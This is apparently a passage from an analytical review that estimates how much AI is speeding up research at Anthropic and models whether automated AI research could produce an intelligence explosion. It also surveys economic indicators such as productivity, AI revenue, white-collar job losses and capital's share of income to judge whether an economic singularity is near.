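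A more specific objection is that Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that companies have a strong incentive to give researchers more computing power for experiments as they become more productive. If Anthropic did this in proportion to the productivity gain, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50 percent. The incentive is real, but it doesn't show that Anthropic obtained the extra computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes that growth in computing power has not accelerated. He suggests instead that some of the speedup came from progress becoming easier, for example because reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and error, opened up new ways to improve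 them.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If overall progress has doubled, researchers must be getting much more than twice as much done. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to calculate how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

Her calculation starts from the fact that AI improves through both more training compute and better methods, which let a company get more from the same computers. METR found that the growth of training compute hadn't sped up, so better methods must account for the whole acceleration. Suppose they used to provide a share s of all progress. For total progress to double while the compute part stays the same, progress in methods must speed up by a factor of

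(2 − (1 − s)) / s = (1 + s) / s

The factor is 2.5 if methods provided two-thirds of earlier progress, and 3 if they provided half. Cotra considered 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but used 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

She then assumed that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are equally important. If computing power stays on its old path, the pace of progress in methods is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour.

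The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy improvements faster, so they need more labour to keep the new pace. Cotra thought that after several months of faster progress, the uplift might have to be around ten, but she stressed that the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

A tenfold uplift would be worth more than a tenfold increase in staff, since large teams spend much of their time coordinating. Cotra compares it to working in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Her result is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic employees had reported informally. This agreement adds only a little support for her result, because the developers in the 2025 trial judged their own speed so badly.

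The calculation is useful mainly because it makes the assumptions visible. The first row of the table assumes that progress doubles, that methods were responsible for two-thirds of earlier progress, and that labour and experiments are equally important. Each later row changes one assumption, and all of them leave out the final adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| Assumption | Speedup of progress in methods | Labour uplift |
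|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Methods provided only half of earlier progress | 3 | 9 |
| AI caused only 80% of the acceleration | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Overall progress sped up by 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Overall progress sped up by 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Labour has Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Labour has a weight of only 0.3 | 2.5 | 21 |
| Computing power for experiments got the same boost as labour | 2.5 | 2.5 |

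Small changes in the measured speedup have large effects on the estimated uplift because the calculation squares the speedup. METR's lower figure of 1.4 implies an uplift of under three, close to Kwa's estimate from July. The last row corresponds to Tadepalli's objection that if researchers had proportionally more computing power for their experiments, they could have produced the same acceleration with much less help from AI.

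The less weight labour is given relative to computing power, the more AI must have raised researchers' productivity to produce the measured speedup. If someone thinks computing power is the main bottleneck but finds such a large productivity gain implausible, they have reason to doubt either the bottleneck or the measured speedup.

### How well the estimates fit together

The estimates of labour uplift at Anthropic in 2026 range from less than two to twelve:

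| Date | Basis | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| February | Staff survey, as reported by Todd | 2 |
| March | Anthropic's poll of research staff | 4 |
| April | Redwood Research, Greenblatt's estimate | 1.55 |
| July | Kwa, from the amount of code | 2.5 |
| November | Cotra, from the speedup of progress | about 10 |
| November | Informal staff reports cited by Cotra | about 12 |

Some of the increase is probably real, because Anthropic's models improved during the year. But faster coding alone is unlikely to explain the difference between Kwa's figure and Cotra's. Code output per person grew from 5.8 to 8 times its old level between the first and second quarters. Two more quarters of growth at that rate would bring it to about 15 times the old level, which implies an uplift of about 3.9 by Kwa's formula. For an uplift of ten, researchers would also have to do all their other work more than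 six times as fast. In June, Anthropic still described choosing problems and judging results as work in which people had the advantage.

An uplift of about fourfold would fit most of the evidence better. Greenblatt calculated in April that a true fourfold uplift would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, which is well within METR's range. It would also mean that he had underestimated how quickly AI would become useful, since according to Mowshowitz he had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing how its researchers now divide their time and how much of the new code they would have thought worth writing by hand.

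## Would faster research keep accelerating or fade?

AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive and then stops getting more useful to them. Progress jumps to a faster pace, then slows again as the easy improvements run out. Progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement sped up research by more than the increasing difficulty of finding the next one slowed it down.

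Economists have a standard model of this balance, which Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Several recent studies of intelligence explosions adapt it.

### A model of the loop

The model tracks the quality of AI software, A. If A doubles, AI systems need half as much computing power to do the same work. Research labour, E, is the amount of work that goes into improving the software. A then rises at the speed

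dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where dA/dt is the increase in A per unit of time. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41 percent faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve.

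As long as people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers, and a company has to keep hiring to keep its pace. Full automation changes this. The researchers are now AI systems, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many of them. E is then proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to

A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

This rises with A if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually state the condition using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, holds steady if r is 1, and fades if r is below 1. An r of 2 means that doubling the research input quadruples software quality in the long run.

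Better software may also make AI researchers more capable rather than more numerous. Chan and colleagues treat the two as equivalent by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to software quality, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

### Three cases

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates from three fields of AI. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes only 76 percent as long. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for the efficiency of training. Nine doublings then take

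4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The table compares this example with a steady case, where λ = β, and a fading case, where λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0. In the fading case, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the one before.

| | Accelerating | Steady | Fading |
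|---|---|---|---|
| Months until the 1st doubling is complete | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd doubling | 7.9 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 3rd doubling | 10.6 | 13.5 | 16.9 |
| 4th doubling | 12.6 | 18.0 | 25.3 |
| Pace after the 4th doubling, compared with the start | 2.9 times | 1 time | 0.4 times |

After two doublings, the accelerating case is about a month ahead of the steady one. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are uncertain by two or three months of progress, so if software quality is equally hard to measure, nobody could tell the cases apart at that point. The gap grows to three months at the third doubling and more than five at the fourth. An observer would need about a year to be fairly confident that progress was accelerating. By then the pace would have nearly tripled, and it would reach ten times its starting level less than five months later.

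METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled doesn't show whether the acceleration would continue or fade. People still do part of the research there, and handing more of it to AI can raise the pace for a while even if r is below 1.

The 17-month figure depends not only on r, the ratio of λ to β, but also on the difference between them. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers get in one another's way. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but each doubling would take 87 percent as long as the last and the tenfold pace would arrive after 32 months.

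### Estimates of r

The averages in the example come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which measured research input by the number of published papers and output by estimated efficiency gains. The central estimate of r was 1.26 for computer vision (90 percent interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). For reinforcement learning, the interval was 0.38 to 2.71. Taken at face value, these figures make acceleration more likely than not, but two of the three intervals include values well below 1.

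Ho and Whitfill don't think the figures should be taken at face value. Papers are a poor measure of research effort because ideas cross between fields. Language models, for example, use "residual connections", which were heavily inspired by work on computer vision. They had only an average growth rate of output for each field, so they had to assume constant progress. They also concede that a λ above 1 is unrealistic, and hope that their data can give a better estimate of the ratio than of the separate exponents.

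Some of the errors probably make r look too high. AI companies used far more computing power every year, and some software improvements, such as the Transformer, help only at large scale. If computing power had stayed fixed, as it roughly would in an explosion driven by software alone, those improvements would have helped much less.

Other errors make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements to an AI model after its initial training, such as better use of tools. They also leave out differences in talent. In the standard model of research, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If a few brilliant AI researchers can do what any number of mediocre ones cannot, then better AI models add more to research than you would expect from counting them.

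Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research input from OpenAI's own growth after 2022. Staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training roughly tripled. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, which is about its share of research spending. In terms of continuous growth rates,

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is very close to the dividing line, and well below the 1.89 they got for language models by counting papers.

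### Computing power for experiments

A more serious problem is the shortage of computers for experiments that Erdil and Barnett expect. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for it assumes that research effort is proportional to

computing power^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

If labour has a weight of one third, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26 percent. The loop then accelerates only if r is above 3, and none of the central estimates comes close to that. Greenblatt gave labour a weight of 0.55, which lowers the threshold to about 1.8. The estimate of r for language models is just above that.

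These formulas assume that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computers. If it can't, there is a ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research. Economists measure how well labour substitutes for computing power with a number, ρ (rho), which is more negative the worse the substitute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make today's software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour and computing power start with equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 for ρ = −0.2, 4 for −0.5, and 2 for −1. With a ceiling of 30, two months of research at full speed would bring five years of progress at today's pace. With a ceiling of 2, full automation could at most double the pace, which would be barely noticeable to anyone who had already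 seen it double.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Its two versions of the model give opposite results. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, labour and computing power are good substitutes. But if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the two are strong complements, and software alone can't sustain an explosion. More efficient software wouldn't remove this obstacle by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion.

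Much depends on whether small experiments reveal what works in large models. Researchers can already predict some properties of large training runs from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better. Yet companies behave as if large experiments were worth the money. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs.

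A fixed supply of computers could also limit the gains from better methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the efficiency of initial training has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, a better method helps only a company with enough computing power to use it. Automated researchers could then produce many excellent methods that would be useless until somebody built more data centres.

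### Tasks that AI can't do

If people still have to do a tenth of the research, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to ten times, however fast the AI is. But if the human share falls to 5 percent, the limit doubles to twenty times, and if the share keeps halving every six months, the limit keeps doubling too. Research can therefore keep accelerating without ever being fully automated, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough.

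Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two conditions for research to keep accelerating. AI has to take over new research tasks quickly, or human work becomes the bottleneck. It also has to become cheaper to run, or a company spreads the same number of AI researchers over more and more tasks. Fast progress on one condition can't make up for slow progress on the other.

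Tadepalli used METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. That gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The return for the efficiency condition is much closer to the threshold, at 1.07, because the efficiency of AI software grew about 2.5-fold a year while the research workforce grew about 2.4-fold.

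Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible range of each input, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli points out that this isn't a 49 percent chance of an explosion. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which makes it too optimistic. It also includes AI with better research judgment than any human only as a gain in efficiency, which may make it too pessimistic.

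The limits on software also matter less if AI improves hardware at the same time. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research fields whose advances help one another, in an economy where higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, growth reaches a mathematical singularity within six years when software research is fully automated, even if other fields are only 5 percent automated. Tasks that resist automation don't change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. But Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they will hold research back.

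Six years is much longer than the 17 months in the software example. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also suggests that the slower loops are more dependable. It puts the chance that a loop can sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production.

### The time each round takes

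Training time could also slow the progress in the 17-month example. Some of the largest training runs last three months, but each doubling from the third onward takes less time than that, and the ninth takes about two weeks. A company might avoid the delay by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training, or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Without them, each new model would have to bring several doublings at once to keep up the example's pace.

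Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows why this delay matters so much. In the standard model, if r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating and is also singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date. In the example, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 19 months. But the equation treats improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. Real AI systems improve in rounds, whose length Ord calls the generation time.

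Ord proves that growth in rounds is singular only if two conditions hold. Quality has to grow without limit, and the generation times have to shrink so fast that their total is finite. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in 1985. Computing speed was doubling about every two years. If AI did the research behind each doubling, faster computers would also make the researchers faster. The first doubling would take two years, the second one year and the third half a year. The total is

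2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into four years.

Growth may not be singular even if the generation time approaches zero. Suppose the rounds take 2 years, then 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on. Each is shorter than the last, but the total time grows without limit. Ten rounds take about 6 years, a thousand take 15, and a million take 29. Only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, so growth can't be singular, no matter how much each round adds.

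With a fixed generation time, growth can still be faster than any exponential. If A starts at 2 and each year's research squares it, the following values are 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The percentage growth increases every year, yet A is finite on every date. Ord expects something like this to be much more common than singular growth, because generation times probably can't get close to zero. Rewriting the software that directs an AI model can take seconds, but repeated rewrites soon stop helping if the model stays the same. Training a new model takes much longer, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades.

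Suppose that no round in Solomonoff's example could take less than three months. After four years, computers would be 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast, and their speed would then double every three months. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could well follow this pattern. Growth would speed up while AI replaced slow human steps, settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time stopped shrinking, and then level off at a limit set by the hardware, methods or training data.

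Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a related limit. In the standard models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether a company has a thousand of them or a billion. In practice, people can divide research into only so many useful tasks at once, some discoveries have to wait for others, and no number of researchers could finish a week-long experiment in five minutes.

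Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable at a particular date. A growth model that predicts this must stop describing the world before that date. A technological singularity also doesn't require growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace, which could easily be too fast for people to follow.

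If monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 percent kept rising in the same pattern, growth would never become singular, though the early data might look like the approach to a singularity. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes next.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask the more modest question of whether AI can now keep speeding up its own progress without adding human researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It could be temporary, and humans could still do some of the research.

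Their condition multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

- the return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- the increase in research effort that comes from more capable AI
- the increase in AI capabilities that comes from more efficient algorithms

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep the pace steady. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capabilities, so each 4.5-point gain has to at least double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 percent per point.

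They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable benefit. If researchers had become four times as productive by the time of Anthropic's survey in 2026, each point added about 9 percent. This is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues doubt the fourfold figure, and if labour counts for half of research effort, a fourfold labour uplift only doubles the total, so each point adds about 4 percent. On the same assumption, Cotra's much higher uplift of ten would give about 7 percent.

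But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last 4 doubled it again. The average would still be 9 percent per point, but each of the last 4 points would have added 19 percent, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

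The threshold is just as uncertain. By one estimate they cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, so the 9 percent estimate would already exceed it. But research effort may now be growing much faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless efficiency growth sped up to match, the return to research would be lower and the threshold higher.

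An acceleration could also be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI is likely to improve some parts of its own development much more than others. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed. Amdahl's law also applies to training, where speeding up one kind of computation helps less and less once the others take most of the time. Progress would look explosive while AI improved the parts it was good at, then slow down until it learned to improve the rest.

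### The measurements that would decide it

The most valuable missing number is how quickly better software is lowering the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance. Existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. In Tadepalli's simulations, no explosion occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

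AI companies could publish several of the other quantities:

- How they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. This would show how fast research effort is really growing, and so whether r is above 1.
- How much research work still needs a person, and how fast that share is falling.
- Their current generation times, as Ord suggests, especially for initial training and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. If a round still took three months after AI had taken over most of the work, the fastest scenarios would become much less plausible.

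The effect of computing power is harder to learn from company records, because companies have expanded their staff and computers together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also want to test whether methods that work in small models keep working in large ones, though a test at the largest scale would cost as much as a leading company's training run. As a much cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would bring little, a shortage of computers would probably hold back automated research too.

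## Would the economy show it beforehand?

Many of the numbers that would show whether automated research can sustain itself exist only inside AI companies, but governments publish economic statistics on a fixed schedule. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) uses those statistics to test whether growth is about to explode. It defines an economic singularity as output growth of more than 20 percent a year, which is close to the pace required for Christiano's four-year doubling.

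### Nordhaus's tests

People want food and houses as well as software, and production takes labour, energy and materials. Better computers can cause explosive growth only if they replace these other inputs. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily companies switch from labour to capital (machines, buildings and software) when capital gets cheaper.

If the elasticity is below 1, labour remains the bottleneck however cheap computers become. If it is above 1, companies switch so readily that capital's share of income climbs toward 100 percent. The effect on growth follows from a standard formula:

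growth of output = α × (h + growth of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is capital's share of income and h is the yearly improvement in information technology. As α approaches 1, the slow growth of the human workforce stops mattering. Output then depends on capital, and reinvesting that output adds more capital, which is better each year, so the growth rate keeps rising.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, an h of 10 percent and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth took about 70 years to explode, and it passed 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reached roughly 80 percent. By year 80, wages were tripling annually, although workers received only a tiny share of total income.

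The model suggests several things to look for, and Nordhaus checked them against American data:

- Productivity growth should rise. It had fallen instead, from a peak in the 1950s to about 1 percent a year between 2000 and 2014.
- Capital's share of income should rise. It had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, a pace that would bring it to 80 percent around 2100.
- Computers and software should make up more and more of the capital stock. Their share was growing, but would need over a century to dominate.
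- Capital goods should get cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate. Their relative price fell by 1.4 percent a year from 1960 to 1990 but by only 0.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2012.

He concluded that a singularity was at least a century away. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson pointed out that four of the six predictions in an early version of the paper had the wrong sign.

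The model's weak point is its dependence on the elasticity. Nordhaus found that the elasticity was close to 1 but couldn't tell whether it was above or below 1. It could also change. An AI that did whole jobs would replace workers far more easily than a spreadsheet does, so trends from before it existed would be a poor guide to what followed.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out what could happen then. Labour would become something that investment can produce, like any other equipment. In their simplest model, which has no technological progress at all, output grows by more than 30 percent a year if

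cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of income that the economy saves. They estimated that enough hardware to match a human brain cost about $15,000, which means a savings rate of 20 percent would be enough. Many countries save that much. The missing part is software that uses the hardware as well as a brain does.

### The same tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) continues Nordhaus's project with three of his indicators and nine others. On 1 July 2026, the lab graded six of the twelve as neutral, including output growth and productivity growth. Four gave mild evidence of a transformation, including electricity generation and real interest rates. The remaining two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, gave strong evidence. Overall, the lab saw "no decisive evidence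 of transformation".

To grade an indicator, the lab simulates the values it might have taken if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A reading in the top fifth of those values counts as mild evidence, and one in the top twentieth counts as strong. Six of the twelve indicators reached at least mild, compared with the two or three expected by chance if nothing unusual were happening and the indicators were unrelated. But both of the strong indicators were already rising long before generative AI, and the lab chose to count the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Their grades show that a slow shift from labour to capital has continued, but not that AI sped it up.

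The lab also dropped one of Nordhaus's tests because economists disagree about which way the measure would move. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, whereas the lab's researchers think each unit of capital would eventually produce much more output.

The main indicators would behave differently on the different views, at least in the years before the decisive AI systems arrive:

| Indicator | Economy-first view | Research-first view | Diffusion view |
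|---|---|---|---|
| Output and productivity growth | Far above normal | Near the old pace | Slightly higher, over decades |
| AI revenue and investment | Revenue in the trillions of dollars | Enough to pay for research computers | Investment well ahead of useful adoption |
| Employment | Upheaval in many occupations | Losses mainly in software and research | Slow change in what jobs involve |
| Capital's share of income | Rises quickly | Rises late | Drifts |

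The sudden-jump view makes roughly the same predictions as the diffusion view until the jump.

### Output and productivity

Quarterly productivity growth is a poor early warning because the estimates can change a lot within a month. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the government's first estimate, that American output per hour worked grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent. A month later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the figure to 4.9 percent, the highest since the pandemic year of 2020.

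Growth over four quarters is steadier. The bureau first put it at 2.1 percent, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and then revised it to 2.4 percent. American productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. The average since 1947 is 2.2 percent, so growth has returned to normal after a weak decade.

If AI caused the improvement, the industries that can use it most should be pulling ahead. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), sorts industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity seems to grow faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services. But the trends in all three groups have been fairly consistent over time, so the gap doesn't look like a recent effect of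 AI.

AI's effect looks larger in a narrower comparison. The economist Stephen Brown noticed that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell, and inferred that AI was contributing substantially to productivity growth (Fortune, February 2026). He may be right about this sector, where proponents of every view expect AI to have its earliest effects.

Many Americans use AI at work, but far fewer people use it every day. According to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier, but only about 13 percent of working-age adults used it daily. Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026) calls the evidence on productivity in the whole economy "early and mixed" and estimates that Americans get $172 billion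 a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. Output statistics leave out this extra value, but it equals only about half a percent of the American economy.

Some of AI's contribution to growth comes from building it. Soto and colleagues found that combined investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers contributed meaningfully to American growth from 2025 to early 2026, though equipment imports offset much of the effect in some quarters. A country that builds a data centre records higher output that year even if the computers inside are never used. Growth of this kind doesn't show that AI has started to transform other industries, which the economy-first view requires.

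### Revenue and investment

AI companies' revenue shows what customers will pay for. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year, mostly because of Anthropic. In an October article, Todd reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July.

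Revenue of $100 billion is still less than a thousandth of world output, though by Christiano's estimate it shifts the odds about threefold toward the economy-first view. If revenue grew between 3.2-fold and 4.7-fold a year, it would reach $1 trillion in the first half of 2028 and $10 trillion a year and a half to two years later. For the economy-first view to be right, something like this has to happen before AI companies automate their research. On the research-first view, revenue matters mainly because it pays for computers.

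Investment in AI is much larger than the revenue from it. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five biggest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, up from $155 billion in 2022, and that forecasters expected spending to roughly double in 2026. Spending on this scale could bankrupt the companies if profits didn't grow to match. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a sensible company would spend this much only if it expected a boom that multiplied productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7.

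That is a large boom for one industry, not a singularity. It also shows only what a few companies believe. Railway investors in the 1840s made a similar bet, and many lost their money even though railways did change the world.

Todd also suggests watching the price of computing power. The cost of renting AI chips used to fall by about 30 percent a year, but in early 2026 it rose by 30 percent in four months. Renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour at the time. If AI could fully replace a remote office worker, companies would bid against one another for the chips to run it, and Todd thinks the price could approach a typical white-collar wage of $50 an hour. A rise like that would be hard to explain on the diffusion view. It would also appear well before any boom in output, although it wouldn't show whether the buyers were automating offices or AI research.

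### Missing jobs

The most cited evidence that AI affects employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The comparison controlled for anything that affected a whole company at once, such as a drop in its sales, so such shocks can't easily explain the result.

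A year later the gap had become visible in national totals. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The report found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

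The report warns that AI may not explain the whole gap. American interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, which made it more expensive for companies to expand. Many had also hired far more people than they needed during the pandemic and spent the following years reducing their staff. The timing supports both explanations, since white-collar employment was already falling in April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and could do very little office work unaided.

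The size of the gap also depends on the trend. If the natural growth of white-collar work had slowed by two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, no jobs would be missing.

Comparisons between groups of workers are better evidence because high interest rates and pandemic hiring affected many occupations. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements that were for beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying industries. But software companies both overhired in the pandemic and adopted AI early,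 so these comparisons can't fully separate the two causes.

Edlich and Slok (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, which compared 321 occupations using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude. They found slower wage growth in occupations exposed to AI and no detectable effect on employment. However, they counted workers of all ages together, which could hide a loss of beginners' jobs. The effect on wages was largest among low-paid service workers, who seem unlikely to be the first people AI would replace, so other explanations, such as a general cooling of pay after the pandemic, are hard to dismiss.

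The losses are concentrated among young people in work that AI does well, such as programming, which best fits the research-first view and the early part of the diffusion view. If the economy-first view were right, the losses should by now be spreading to other ages and occupations, but Soto and colleagues had not seen this by July.

### Disruption without acceleration

Jobs can vanish while the economy grows at its usual pace. Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit, and AI takes over the work of five of them at no cost. If those five never find other work, output stays at 100 and productivity rises once, by about 5 percent. If all five find equally productive work, output rises to 105, so output grows more in the case with less disruption.

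Even the more optimistic outcome wouldn't be an acceleration by Nordhaus's standard. If it took five years, it would add about one percentage point to annual growth. Growth keeps rising only if AI takes over more work every year and the economy uses the freed workers or extra income. Tasks that are both slow and essential may prevent this.

A much worse job market is therefore compatible with every view. In September 2026 Anthropic published scenarios for three levels of disruption. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, reported that losses on that scale could come within four years. By the Burning Glass count, one in five would be over six million jobs, or about 1.6 million a year. The decline since April 2023 has averaged 200,000 a year. Losses eight times as fast would cause a political crisis, but output might still grow by 3 percent.

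### Capital's share of income

This indicator has moved the way Nordhaus's model predicts. In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.7 percent of business output as pay and benefits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The other 47.3 percent went mostly to the owners of capital. At the pace Nordhaus measured, that share would take about 70 more years to reach 80 percent.

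Capital's share of income has been rising for decades, and economists don't fully understand why. It also includes some income that has little to do with machines, such as mineral royalties and part of what self-employed people earn. A record low in labour's share would be much more informative if the decline had clearly sped up since AI became useful.

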